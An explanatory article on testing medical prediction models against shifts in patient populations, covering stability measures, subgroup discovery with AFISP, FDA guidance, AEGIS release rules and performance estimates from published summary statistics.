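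Searching by reweighting also greatly exaggerated the harm. Its estimates of accuracy under the shifts it selected averaged 82.1%, but the true average was 88.9%. With only 1,000 images, the search could give large weights to combinations of features on which the model happened to have made mistakes.

A typical shift found with the approximation raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92.4% to 86.8%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size reduced accuracy as much. An evaluator who tried only a few random shifts would probably have missed the model's reliance on these features.

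The researchers then raised the limit. This table shows the model's average accuracy under the shifts that the approximation selected.

| Limit on the shift | True accuracy | Estimate from the approximation | Estimate from reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% |

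An evaluator should therefore use the approximation to find a shift and reweighting to estimate its effect. This combination's estimates were within about 2.5 percentage points of the true accuracy at every limit. But at a limit of 10, searching by reweighting found worse shifts, which lowered true accuracy to 59.6%, although it estimated their accuracy at 13%. For large changes, the recommended procedure gives a reliable estimate for one harmful shift, but others may do more damage.

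The experiment was also easier than a hospital evaluation would be, because the researchers had written the rules that linked the features and so knew which variables each feature depended on. A hospital evaluator has to work out from incomplete records what makes doctors order a test.

### Starting from the acceptable loss

A hospital may find it easier to say how many errors it could tolerate than how much its patients or doctors might change. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) therefore start from the highest acceptable loss, *y*, and look for the smallest shift that reaches it. The size of that shift is the model's stability. They compare this to the debate over smoking and lung cancer, in which the link became credible partly because a hidden cause would have had to be implausibly strong to account for it.

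They measure the size of a shift by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the share of each kind of case before the change and *q* its share afterwards, the divergence is

*D*(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *q* × log(*q*/*p*),

where *P* and *Q* are the old and new distributions and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. To get a sense of the scale, imagine removing some kinds of case completely and keeping the others in their original proportions. Removing a tenth of the data in this way gives a divergence of 0.105, and removing half gives 0.69.

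If *R* is the expected loss for a kind of case, the stability is

*I*(*y*) = the minimum of *D*(*Q*‖*P*) over all *Q* with E_Q[*R*] ≥ *y*.

Suppose two models are each wrong about 10% of people, and the limit is 20%. Model A has an error rate of 5% in half of the groups and 15% in the other half. Even if everyone belonged to the worse groups, its error rate would be only 15%. No reweighting of the groups can raise its error rate to the limit, so its stability is infinite.

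Model B is wrong about 5% of people in a group that makes up 90% of the population, and 55% of people in the remaining tenth. If that tenth grew to 30%, the error rate would be 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%. The divergence of this change is

0.3 × log(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.9) ≈ 0.154,

about the same as removing 14% of the data. An ordinary test would not distinguish the two models, but B is much more vulnerable to a change in who uses it.

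Like the worst-case search, the calculation has to use expected losses for groups of people. If it used each person's recorded loss of 0 or 1 instead, both models would have the same stability, about 0.044.

If a hospital has a kind of patient missing from the records, its divergence from the records is infinite, so even a model with infinite stability can fail there.

### Finding the smallest harmful shift

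With thousands of kinds of case, an evaluator could not try every possible distribution. The dual form of the problem replaces this search with a search for a single number, λ:

*I*(*y*) = the maximum over λ of {λ*y* − log E_P[exp(λ*R*)]}.

Namkoong and colleagues estimate the stability by averaging exp(λ*R*) over the evaluation data and finding the λ that makes the expression largest. For Model B, this λ is about 2.70, and the expression is 0.540 − 0.386 = 0.154, as before.

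The same λ also determines the harmful shift. Each case gets a weight proportional to exp(λ*R*), which statisticians call an exponential tilt. Among all distributions with an average loss of *y*, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from the original. In Model B's weak group, the weight before rescaling is exp(2.70 × 0.55), or about 4.41, compared with 1.14 in the other group. Rescaled to average 1, the weights are 3 and 0.78, so the weak group grows from 10% to 30% of the population.

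The tilt raises weights gradually as the expected loss rises, whereas the worst-case search keeps or drops cases at a cut-off. Both look only for harmful shifts, without checking whether a hospital could experience them. If the smallest harmful shift is unrealistic, the smallest realistic harmful shift must be at least as large, so the stability value may make the model look more fragile than it is.

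### Predicting visits to the doctor

Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on models that predict whether a low-income American visited a doctor's office in the two weeks before being surveyed. The data included 396 variables and came from the National Health Interview Survey, a large survey run by the US government. The researchers chose a model for later years as an analyst in 2015 would have to, then checked the choice against data up to 2018.

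They compared logistic regression, a random forest and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier mistakes. They allowed only a few core variables to change, such as health, education, employment, enrolment in Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and home visits by health professionals. For each model, they fitted a second model to estimate the expected error for people with the same values of the core variables. They set the limit at an error rate of 44%, about three times LightGBM's rate in 2015.

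| Model | Accuracy in 2015 | Stability | Share of data whose removal would be an equally large shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 85.1% | 0.638 | 47% |
| Random forest | 84.7% | 0.709 | 51% |
| Logistic regression | 85.0% | 0.965 | 62% |

An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have chosen LightGBM, which was ahead by a tiny margin. In later years its accuracy fell substantially, while that of the other two models held steady. Its AUROC also fell, so a poor choice of threshold does not fully explain the decline. Namkoong and colleagues found that LightGBM relied too heavily on the number of home visits by health professionals, which changed greatly over the period.

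The stability measure, calculated only from 2015 data, correctly identified the weakest model. A limit of 44% is high, close to the error rate of a coin toss, but LightGBM was also the least stable at other limits between 28% and 50%.

The measure was worse at predicting the size of the differences. The random forest's stability was much closer to LightGBM's than to logistic regression's, yet in later years the random forest performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. A random guess would pick the worst of three models a third of the time, so this single study is only modest evidence that stability predicts later performance.

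A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Namkoong and colleagues compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue, where each job's penalty grows the longer it waits. A neural network had the lowest average penalty, 1,869 compared with 1,904 for a simple established rule. With the limit set at twice the network's average penalty, the simple rule was slightly more stable, at 0.236 compared with 0.225, and its advantage grew at higher limits. The researchers also tested five changes to how fast jobs arrived or how fast the system served them, and the simple rule held up better. But they chose these changes themselves, and real disruptions might favour the network.

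### Why high limits are hard to estimate

As the limit *y* rises, λ rises too, and the average of exp(λ*R*) depends increasingly on the few cases with the highest losses. Suppose the limit for Model B were 50% instead of 20%. Its weak tenth would have to grow to 90% of the population, so each person in it would get a weight of 9. The 1,000 records would then have an effective sample size of about 123, compared with 692 at the 20% limit.

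The difficulty is greater when a loss has no maximum, as with the money a lender might lose. Namkoong and colleagues study losses whose probability falls roughly in proportion to exp(−σ*R*) as *R* gets large, where σ sets how quickly high losses become rare. For moderate limits, the typical error of the stability estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. Once σ*y* exceeds 2α, where α is a number between ½ and 1 that describes the shape of the distribution, it shrinks only in proportion to

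*n* to the power −α/(σ*y*),

apart from smaller factors. When α/(σ*y*) is ¼, an evaluator needs 16 times as many cases to halve the error, instead of four times as many.

Namkoong and colleagues also prove that no other method of estimating stability can do substantially better across all distributions of this kind. Two populations that differ only in their rarest and largest losses can differ in stability even though samples from them look alike. If the evaluator doesn't know σ either, the error may shrink no faster than 1/log *n*, so halving it could require increasing the sample from 1,000 cases to a million.

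A very high limit is likely to give an imprecise estimate, so it may be better to report stability over a range of lower limits. Plotting stability over this range also shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the limit.

### The s-value and other ways of measuring a shift

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) applies the same idea to statistical estimates, such as the average effect of a treatment. It looks for the smallest shift that would bring the estimate to zero, since a larger shift could change the estimate's sign. If the divergence of this smallest shift is *D*, the s-value is exp(−*D*), which lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that a small shift could overturn the finding, so lower s-values are better, unlike stability, for which higher values are better.

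Removing some kinds of case and keeping the remaining fraction *s* of the data in its original proportions is a shift with an s-value of *s*. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating any s-value above 0.6 as a warning, though they add that the right threshold depends on how much change one expects. Above 0.6, a shift smaller than removing 40% of the data in this way could overturn the finding.

They demonstrate the s-value on Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that statisticians use to show why one should plot data. The fitted line has a slope of 0.5 in all four, and the usual significance test gives the same result, but the s-values are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. The second dataset follows a curve that rises and then falls, so a different mix of inputs could flatten the line, and the s-value of 0.63 is a useful warning of this.

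The fourth dataset shows a weakness of the measure. Ten of its eleven points share the same input, so the slope depends entirely on the remaining point. That point is higher than all the others, so no reweighting can bring the slope to zero, and the s-value is 0, the most stable result possible. Yet a single error in recording that point could change the slope completely. A good s-value, like infinite stability, accounts only for changes in how common the recorded cases are.

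Blanchet and colleagues address this gap by letting the recorded values change as well as the weights. Their measure applies one penalty, θ₁, to changing a case's inputs and another, θ₂, to changing how much the case counts. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and the measure reduces to the kind of stability described above. If θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can change, as when an instrument gives slightly wrong readings. If both are finite, the evaluator can study the two problems together but has to decide how many wrong readings are as serious as a given change in the mix of patients, which is another judgement that can't be made from the data.

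### What the evaluator has to judge

Each method requires the evaluator to know something different about the new setting or about the model's purpose.

| Method | What the evaluator must decide beforehand | What the method produces | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case subpopulation | Which variables may change, and the retained fraction | The highest expected loss | The fraction may permit an absurd change |
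| Parametric robustness set | Which variables may change, in what way and by how much | A harmful change and its estimated loss | The real change may take a form that the evaluator did not include |
| Stability | The highest acceptable loss, and which variables may change | The smallest harmful change and its size | Nobody may know whether a change of that size is likely |

Stability is most useful for comparing models on the same data, because the evaluator can rank them without deciding how much change to expect. To approve a single model, someone still has to judge whether the smallest harmful change could happen. A doctor or hospital manager can assess whether a group of patients could grow from 10% to 30% of the total, but the corresponding divergence of 0.154 means little to a doctor.

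An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by choosing an acceptable loss and then finding the smallest δ that exceeds it. For the crude model at the first hospital, a reasonable limit is an error rate of 10%, since a rule that diagnoses nobody does equally well. With the same δ for every patient, the model reaches this limit at a δ of about 1.21, when doctors test 93% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, or about 19% of all patients. The evaluator can report that, under this kind of shift, the model does worse than diagnosing nobody if doctors test more than about 19% of patients. Any hospital can compare that figure with its own testing rate before using the model. Doctors at the second hospital test 23% of patients, so this comparison would have been enough to warn the hospital.

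## Naming the patients behind a poor result

The result of a worst-case search over dozens of patient characteristics is harder to use than a limit on testing rates. An evaluator may learn that a model performs badly on a certain 10% of patients, who differ from the rest in a combination of age, illnesses and route of admission. Doctors can do little with this result until someone describes those patients to them.

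Experts can look by hand for groups of patients for whom a model performs poorly. They can label every group of interest before the test, which is impractical when there are many, or read through the model's mistakes and look for what the patients have in common. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that automates this work, called AFISP (Algorithmic Framework for Identifying Subgroups with Performance disparities). AFISP builds on the worst-case search of 2021, and its developers included scientists at the FDA.

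### From a low score to a short rule

Subbaswamy and colleagues demonstrated AFISP on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, defined as dying in hospital, moving to intensive care unexpectedly or staying there a long time. The model is an imitation of the Advanced Alert Monitor, which reduced deaths at 19 hospitals, so the findings do not apply to the Monitor itself. The researchers trained the model on records from one hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 admissions to five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network, including that one.

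The evaluator first chooses the features that may describe a group. These features need not be inputs to the model. The study used 91, including age, sex, hospital size, season of admission and more than 80 illnesses. The search could change all of them together.

The evaluator then runs the worst-case search repeatedly, keeping a smaller fraction of patients each time, and plots the model's performance. The search ranks patients by expected loss, because AUROC can't be calculated for a single patient, and the evaluator calculates the AUROC for the patients kept. The AUROC was 0.986 for all patients and 0.919 for the worst 5%. A flat curve would have meant that the search could not find a weak group using these features.

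The evaluator decides which patients to examine by setting a minimum acceptable score. The researchers trained a second, baseline model to stand in for an existing tool and used its AUROC over all patients, 0.944, as the minimum. The main model fell below this at retained fractions of about 10% or less, so they examined the worst 10%, or about 6,100 admissions.

The next step is to describe these patients briefly, using an algorithm called SIRUS. It fits a random forest to distinguish the worst 10% from everyone else, then keeps short conditions that recur across the trees, such as "sepsis and anaemia". In the study, a condition could combine up to three features and had to appear in at least 2.2% of the trees. Conditions that recur are more likely to reappear if someone repeats the analysis on other patients.

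The descriptions are approximate. When the researchers set the fitted rules to flag 80% of the patients in the worst 10%, the rules also flagged about 14% of the other patients. The other patients are nine times as numerous, so only about 39% of those flagged would belong to the worst 10%, and each rule therefore needs its own test.

For each rule, the researchers calculated the AUROC of the matching patients in 100 bootstrap samples and tested whether it was below 0.944. If an evaluator tests 100 harmless rules at the usual 5% level, about five will look harmful by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni method prevents this by requiring the smallest of the 100 p-values to be below 0.05/100, the next below 0.05/99, and so on until one fails. The researchers also dropped any group whose expected loss was less than 0.4 standard deviations above the comparison level, because even a trivial difference can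 be statistically significant in a large group.

Thirteen rules passed. The table shows seven of them.

| Patients | Number | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| Sepsis and anaemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
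| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Low blood oxygen | 1,587 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Nine of the 13 rules combine two features. An evaluator who checked one feature at a time would have found the sepsis patients but missed how much worse the model did on those who also had anaemia.

The list is also repetitive. One rule describes acute respiratory failure, and another describes acute respiratory failure without bronchitis, which excludes only 42 of those patients. Two others have the same description, lung disease with low blood oxygen, but different numbers of patients (310 and 1,468), so one label is probably a mistake. A doctor could summarise the list as patients with breathing problems, patients with sepsis and patients from nursing facilities.

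The researchers tested the rules on the same admissions they had derived them from, so the gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, although the largest are too big to be due to chance.

A more serious difficulty is that AUROC is often lower when calculated only among sick patients, even if the model works no worse for them than for anyone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have respiratory failure and 50 of those deteriorate, compared with 9 of the other 900. A model based only on whether a patient has respiratory failure would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all patients and 0.5 within either group. The overall figure is higher because it includes comparisons between very sick patients and fairly healthy ones, who are easy to tell apart.

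The study compared each group's AUROC with the baseline model's AUROC over all patients. The baseline may have done just as badly on the 562 patients with anaemia and lung disease. If so, a hospital would not protect them by keeping the baseline. Comparing the two models within each group would show whether the baseline did any better.

### Searching every combination

Slice Finder, an earlier algorithm, directly checks every possible slice, meaning a group defined by the values of a few features, such as men with dementia. This is difficult because there are so many slices. With 91 yes-or-no features, about 16,000 slices combine two features and about 970,000 combine three.

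Some features in the hospital study had more than two values, so a search of slices defined by one or two features covered 34,716 slices. Slice Finder flagged 748 as weak. Subbaswamy and colleagues report that these include all 13 of AFISP's groups, but two of those groups have fewer than 400 patients, and they had set Slice Finder to ignore slices that small.

Most of the 748 closely resembled at least one of the 13, and the rest had relatively high AUROCs of about 0.9 or more, so AFISP seems to have missed little of importance here. A doctor can read the 13 descriptions in a few minutes.

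Nobody knows all the groups in real records for which a model performs poorly, so the researchers also created data with a known weak group. They simulated ten yes-or-no features, trained a model that fit the data well, and then replaced the outcomes with coin tosses in a group defined by two of the features. In 50 repetitions, Slice Finder found the group 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 50, but they match the midpoints of confidence intervals for 49 and 43 successes.

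The simulation was an easy test because the group AFISP had to find contained a quarter of the data and no model could have predicted its outcomes. The largest group in the hospital study contained only about 5% of patients, and the model still ranked them well. AFISP could miss groups like these more often than the simulation suggests.

AFISP's advantage is speed. Slice Finder's running time grew much faster than AFISP's as the researchers raised the number of features from 25 to 5,000, which gives about 50 million two-feature slices. An evaluator worried about missing a group can still run the exhaustive search and accept the longer list if there are only a few dozen features.

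Both methods can describe patients only by recorded features. If a model fails for people who speak little English and the records do not include language, no rule can mention language. The performance curve may still fall if other features partly reflect the missing one. The evaluator would then know that the model performs poorly for some group, but not which one. Like reweighting, both methods reveal nothing about patients who are missing from the records.

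### Retraining with more patients from the weakest group

Once an evaluator has named a group, the developer can check whether more data would help. The researchers retrained the model with different numbers of patients from the group with anaemia and lung disease, keeping the rest of the training data fixed. They did this ten times for each number, using a different random sample each time.

The group's AUROC rose as patients were added to the training data. With 2,000 of these patients, it was comparable to that of many of the other 12 groups. The model's AUROC over all patients also improved.

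The additional patients came from the four hospitals whose records the researchers had left out of the original training data. The evaluation data included patients from those hospitals, so the model may have improved partly because its training data now included them, regardless of which patients were added. Adding the same number of other patients from those hospitals would have shown how much the choice of patients mattered.

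Such patients were also scarce in the experiment. The evaluation data were a random 20% of admissions at each hospital and included 562 patients from the group, so the other 80% would contain about 2,250. Reaching 2,000 took nearly all the suitable patients that five hospitals had admitted between 2016 and 2021. A single hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would see about 92 of these patients annually, so it would need more than 20 years to reach 2,000.

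### Choosing a response

If retraining can correct a weakness, the developer should retrain the model and test it on patients from the group. If performance stays flat as the number of patients grows, collecting data from more of them would waste money. The developer could instead try a different kind of model or add inputs that distinguish these patients better.

Until there is a better model, a hospital can warn its staff, for instance that a low score is less reassuring in a patient with anaemia and lung disease. But AUROC does not show whether the model misses patients who deteriorate or raises too many alerts, and those problems need opposite warnings. The evaluator therefore has to measure both in that group, at the alert threshold staff will use.

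A warning also works only if staff know, when they see the score, that the patient belongs to the group. A diagnosis that clerks enter after discharge can help explain a model's errors, but it comes too late to help a nurse on the ward.

Restricting the release makes sense when a group is small and easy to recognise, and the hospital can look after those patients another way. Patients with anaemia and lung disease made up less than 1% of admissions, so a hospital could exclude them and still use the model for nearly everyone. Excluding all patients with sepsis or respiratory failure would be hard to justify, since a warning system exists largely for patients like them.

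If a model fails for many of the patients it is meant to serve and retraining does not help, the hospital should reject it, provided the alternative is better for those patients. The decision is harder when the performance curve falls steeply but no short rule describes the patients for whom the model does poorly. Staff would then not know when to distrust the model, and could not target the problem with a warning or a restriction.

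### What the FDA asks for

The FDA's written advice on AI in medical devices is not binding. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit before marketing a device and how they should manage it afterwards. The FDA published it as a draft in January 2025, and in July 2026 its website still marked it as a draft, not for implementation. MedTech Dive had reported that the FDA would finish it in the 2026 fiscal year only if resources allowed.

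A second document, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), is final. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model and the conditions for making them. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A manufacturer that knew its model performed poorly for one group of patients could use a plan to set out how it would retrain the model on data from more of these patients and what score the new version would have to reach.

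In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, FDA staff describe the test data they look for (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They say the test patients should come from different clinical sites than the training patients, represent the people the device is for, and include enough members of each relevant subgroup to analyse separately. MedTech Dive quotes Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, as saying developers should validate a model in the population that will use it.

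By these standards, an estimate of how a model would perform under a hypothetical change is at most supporting evidence. A reviewer can use it to decide which patients a validation study should include, but it does not replace the study. The FDA funded the 2021 method and its scientists helped develop AFISP, which shows interest in such estimates but does not commit the agency to accepting them. A manufacturer that wants to rely on one can ask the FDA first through a Q-submission, which Petrick and colleagues recommend for questions about whether a test dataset is suitable.

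The FDA may become more flexible for generative AI, which produces text or images and can take almost any input. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the acceptable evidence could range from tests on existing patient data to a new clinical study, depending on the device. Tests on existing data would still use real patients under the conditions in their records, so accepting them would not endorse hypothetical shifts. The discussion paper sets no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

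### Release decisions in AEGIS

A change control plan needs precise rules for deciding whether to release a new version. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) propose such rules in *AEGIS*, a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* led by researchers at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm. Their system tests every new version on a fixed set of patients that developers never use for training. It also runs the version already in use on each new batch of patients and raises an alarm if that version seems unsafe.

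The table gives the conditions from their sepsis example. The system checks the first four rows in order and applies the decision for the first condition that holds. It checks for an alarm separately.

| Decision | Condition in the sepsis example |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity is more than 0.015 below that of the first approved version |
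| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | The distribution of 30% to 70% of the monitored inputs has changed, or a fairness or explainability score is too low |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm about the version in use | It does too badly on new patients, or the distribution of more than 90% of the monitored inputs has changed |

The researchers stress that these limits are illustrative and that a manufacturer would have to justify its own. They ran the system on 11 successive versions of a sepsis model, using records of 20,336 patients from one hospital and some from another. The system approved eight versions and made each of the other three decisions once. But the researchers had designed the later batches to trigger particular decisions, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows its rules.

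One decision shows why reviewers should read such rules closely. The ninth version had a sensitivity of 0.697, which is 0.026 below the first version's 0.723. Under the condition in the table, it should have gone to clinical review. Instead, the system approved it and raised an alarm about the version in use, because the full rules can defer the comparison with the first version. A hospital might reasonably want clinical review in that situation.

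Afdideh and colleagues also tested whether the system could detect a real difference between two hospitals. In batches of 100 patients, the share of changed inputs was always higher for the second hospital than for the first, but it never reached the 30% limit. It reached the limit in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500, with no false alarms. A small hospital might therefore have to collect patient data for months before the system detected a difference. The measure detects only changes in the mix of inputs, and the researchers leave changed relationships for future work.

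Their second example, a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows how much the system's decisions depend on the chosen limits. The score measures how well the model's outline overlaps with an expert's. The system rejected the last five of 12 versions because they scored between 0.698 and 0.723, below the last approved version's 0.742. All five were still above the safety floor of 0.676. The system would have approved them all if the researchers had tolerated a drop of slightly more than 0.019, because each approval lowers the standard for the next version.

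AEGIS evaluates a model mostly by its average performance. Its sepsis example compares sensitivity between the sexes and between age groups, which would not reveal a failure in a group like the patients with anaemia and lung disease. Suppose such a group accounts for 2% of sepsis cases and a new version misses all of them. Overall sensitivity would fall from 0.723 to about 0.709, which is within the permitted drop of 0.015, so AEGIS could still approve the version. A manufacturer could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each group that AFISP identifies.

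## Predicting results at a named site from its published figures

A developer may know which hospital will use a model next but be unable to see the hospital's patient records because of privacy rules or commercial interests. The hospital may still have published averages, such as the share of its patients over 65 or with diabetes. *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (El-Hay and Yanover, 2022) reweights the evaluation data to match these averages, then estimates the model's performance at the hospital by measuring it on the reweighted data.

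### Choosing the weights

Suppose an evaluator has records of 1,000 patients, 30% of whom are over 65. The model makes errors on 12% of the older patients and 4% of the younger ones, so its overall error rate is 6.4%. At the new site, 50% of patients are over 65. The evaluator gives each older patient a weight of 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 and each younger one 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. The predicted error rate is 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 4% = 8%, with an effective sample size of 840.

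Many other weights would also make half the patients older. The evaluator could count one older patient 500 times and ignore the other 299, but the estimate would then depend on a single person. El-Hay and Yanover therefore choose the weights that are closest to equal, as measured by the KL divergence. If *z* lists a patient's values for the published characteristics, these weights have the form

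*w* ∝ exp(ν · *z*),

where ν contains one number for each published average. A computer can search for these few numbers instead of thousands of separate weights. In the age example, ν is about 0.85, which makes an older patient count 2.33 times as much as a younger one. The exponential tilt in the stability calculation has the same form, but it depends on the model's expected loss instead of the patients' characteristics.

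The evaluator then calculates the weighted average loss, as in any other reweighting. For the AUROC, each pair of a sick and a healthy patient is weighted by the product of their weights.

### What averages leave out

Medical studies often describe patients with and without the outcome separately, and these figures are more useful than overall averages. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the second hospital's overall rates of disease and testing would put the crude model's error rate at 13.9%. Separate testing rates for sick and healthy patients would give the true rate of 15%. The method can therefore account for some changed relationships, provided the published figures reflect them.

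Averages rarely show how often characteristics occur together. Suppose that in the age example, half the older patients and a tenth of the younger ones have kidney disease. The model makes errors on 20% of older patients with kidney disease and 4% of everyone else, which gives the same error rates by age as before. The new site reports that 50% of its patients are over 65 and 30% have kidney disease.

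The most even weights preserve the link between age and kidney disease in the records. They make older patients with kidney disease 25% of the total, and the predicted error rate is again 8%. But the published averages would also fit if all the site's patients with kidney disease were over 65, which would make the true rate 8.8%, or if kidney disease were equally common at all ages there, which would make it 6.4%.

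El-Hay and Yanover have to assume the real site resembles the most even solution. They expect this assumption to be more plausible when the published figures are more detailed. In this example, the site could show whether the assumption holds by publishing the share of its older patients who have kidney disease.

### When no suitable weights exist

If a site has smokers and the evaluation data have none, no weights can reproduce the site's smoking rate. In such cases, El-Hay and Yanover look for weights that bring the weighted averages as close as possible to the published ones, with a small penalty for uneven weights. This always produces an estimate, even when the match is poor, so the evaluator has to check how close the averages are.

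El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023) used a stricter rule in a later test on real records, *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*. They first checked for signs of missing overlap. After weighting, they also checked that no characteristic's average differed from the published one by more than 0.1 standard deviations. This permits a gap of five percentage points for a characteristic that half of patients have, and 1.4 points for one that 2% have, which is a large error relative to 2%.

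Two of their databases show why the direction of the prediction matters. One covers American retirees, 97.2% of whom are 65 or older. The other covers employees and their families, 12.4% of whom are under 20 and only 0.7% of whom are 65 or older. The retirees' database contains almost nobody under 20, so no weights could make its records represent the employees' children.

A prediction in the other direction is possible in principle, but each older person in the employees' database would have to count about 139 times. About 16,600 of the database's 2.4 million people are 65 or older. If seizures are equally common at all ages, about 63 of these older people had one, and about 16 of those 63 would be in the quarter of the records set aside for testing. An AUROC based on 16 cases would be very imprecise.

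### Tests against observed results

El-Hay and Yanover first tested the method on simulated data with ten inputs, where they could control how much the new setting differed from the old one. They gave the method the mean and variance of each input, separately for cases with and without the outcome, but not the correlations between inputs. The table shows averages over 200 simulations with 5,000 cases each.

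| Change in the correlations between inputs | AUROC in the original setting | AUROC in the new setting | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 |
| Strong | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 |

An evaluator who assumed no change would have been wrong by about 0.115 in every row. The effect of two inputs on the outcome also differed between the settings, so the method worked even though more than the mix of cases had changed.

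As the errors grew, the weights became less even, and their average divergence from equal weights rose from 0.41 to 4.04. A divergence of 4.04 is as large a shift as removing about 98% of the data. An evaluator can calculate the divergence without any results from the new site, so a high value is a useful warning.

The next test used British family doctors' records to predict surgery or death within three years in patients with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. El-Hay and Yanover trained the models on patients in England and treated Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as new sites. The estimates were much closer to the observed AUROCs than the English results were. But all four nations' records came from one database with one coding system, so the test did not cover differences in coding, which are common between real sites.

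They then used the British records to predict how three stroke risk scores would perform in seven other databases for women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Six of the databases had observed results for the ATRIA score in women of all ages. In three of them, the estimate's confidence interval overlapped the observed AUROC. In two others it did not, but the estimate was still closer to the observed AUROC than the British result was. The other two scores gave similar results.

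This was a harder test, partly because family doctors' records may not mention a stroke if the patient died. The researchers therefore counted deaths as well as strokes in the British data, so the outcome differed from that in the other databases. They could not make estimates for two further scores and two further databases because the necessary averages had not been published.

The 2023 study by El-Hay and colleagues was much larger. It used five American databases with about 8.2 million records of patients taking medication for depression. Its models predicted five outcomes in the year after diagnosis: fractures, seizures, diarrhoea, insomnia and bleeding in the gut. For each outcome and database, the researchers built one model that used only age and sex and another that added 84 items of medical history. Testing each of these 50 models on the other four databases gives up to 200 comparisons.

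For most of the larger models, the estimated AUROC was closer to the observed one than the original AUROC was. For the age-and-sex models, the estimate was sometimes further away. In some of these cases, the overlap checks had blocked an estimate for the larger model, which suggests that the two populations differed greatly in characteristics other than age and sex. The researchers had matched only the characteristics that each model used, but an evaluator of a simple model should probably match others too.

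The estimates of the Brier score were very accurate for both kinds of model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. El-Hay and colleagues treat the score as a measure of calibration and call the accuracy of the estimates intriguing.

A likely explanation is that the outcomes were rare, each affecting less than 5% of the patients in every database. If a share *p* of patients have the outcome, a model that gives everyone the probability *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). For seizures among the employees and their families, that score is about 0.0038, and even a good model can improve on it only slightly. Weights that reproduce the outcome rate would therefore give nearly the right Brier score for almost any reasonable model, so this result is weak evidence about whether the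 method can detect poor calibration.

El-Hay and colleagues expect real external validation will usually still be needed. They recommend the method for comparing candidate models and discarding weak ones early.

### Splitting a drop in performance

The estimate remains useful after the site has tested the model. Suppose the site in the age example observes an error rate of 11%, up 4.6 percentage points from 6.4%. The estimate was 8%, so the age mix accounts for 1.6 of those points, and the other 3 must have another cause.

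The evaluator should first consider whether chance could explain the remainder. With 1,000 patients in each place, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points, so the age mix could explain nearly all of the rise.

If the remainder is real, the relationship between inputs and outcomes may have changed, perhaps because the site treats the same illness differently. An unrecorded cause could have a similar effect. For example, the site's older patients may be frailer than those in the evaluation data, and frailty may be missing from both sets of records.

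The sites may also code or measure variables differently. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUROCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in external tests. It lists differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical workflows as possible reasons. Only a third of the studies it covered included an external test.

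Outcomes are difficult to define. *Large-scale experiment to investigate model sensitivity to database and phenotypes* uses more than 450 models for nine prediction tasks in seven databases to examine how much performance depends on the outcome definition, database and population. An evaluator with access to the original records can run a smaller check by applying the new site's definition to them and retesting the model. If the error rate rises, the definition explains part of the remainder.

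*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* proposes that evaluators list each way a validation study differs from the intended use. The framework does not yet measure how much each difference matters.

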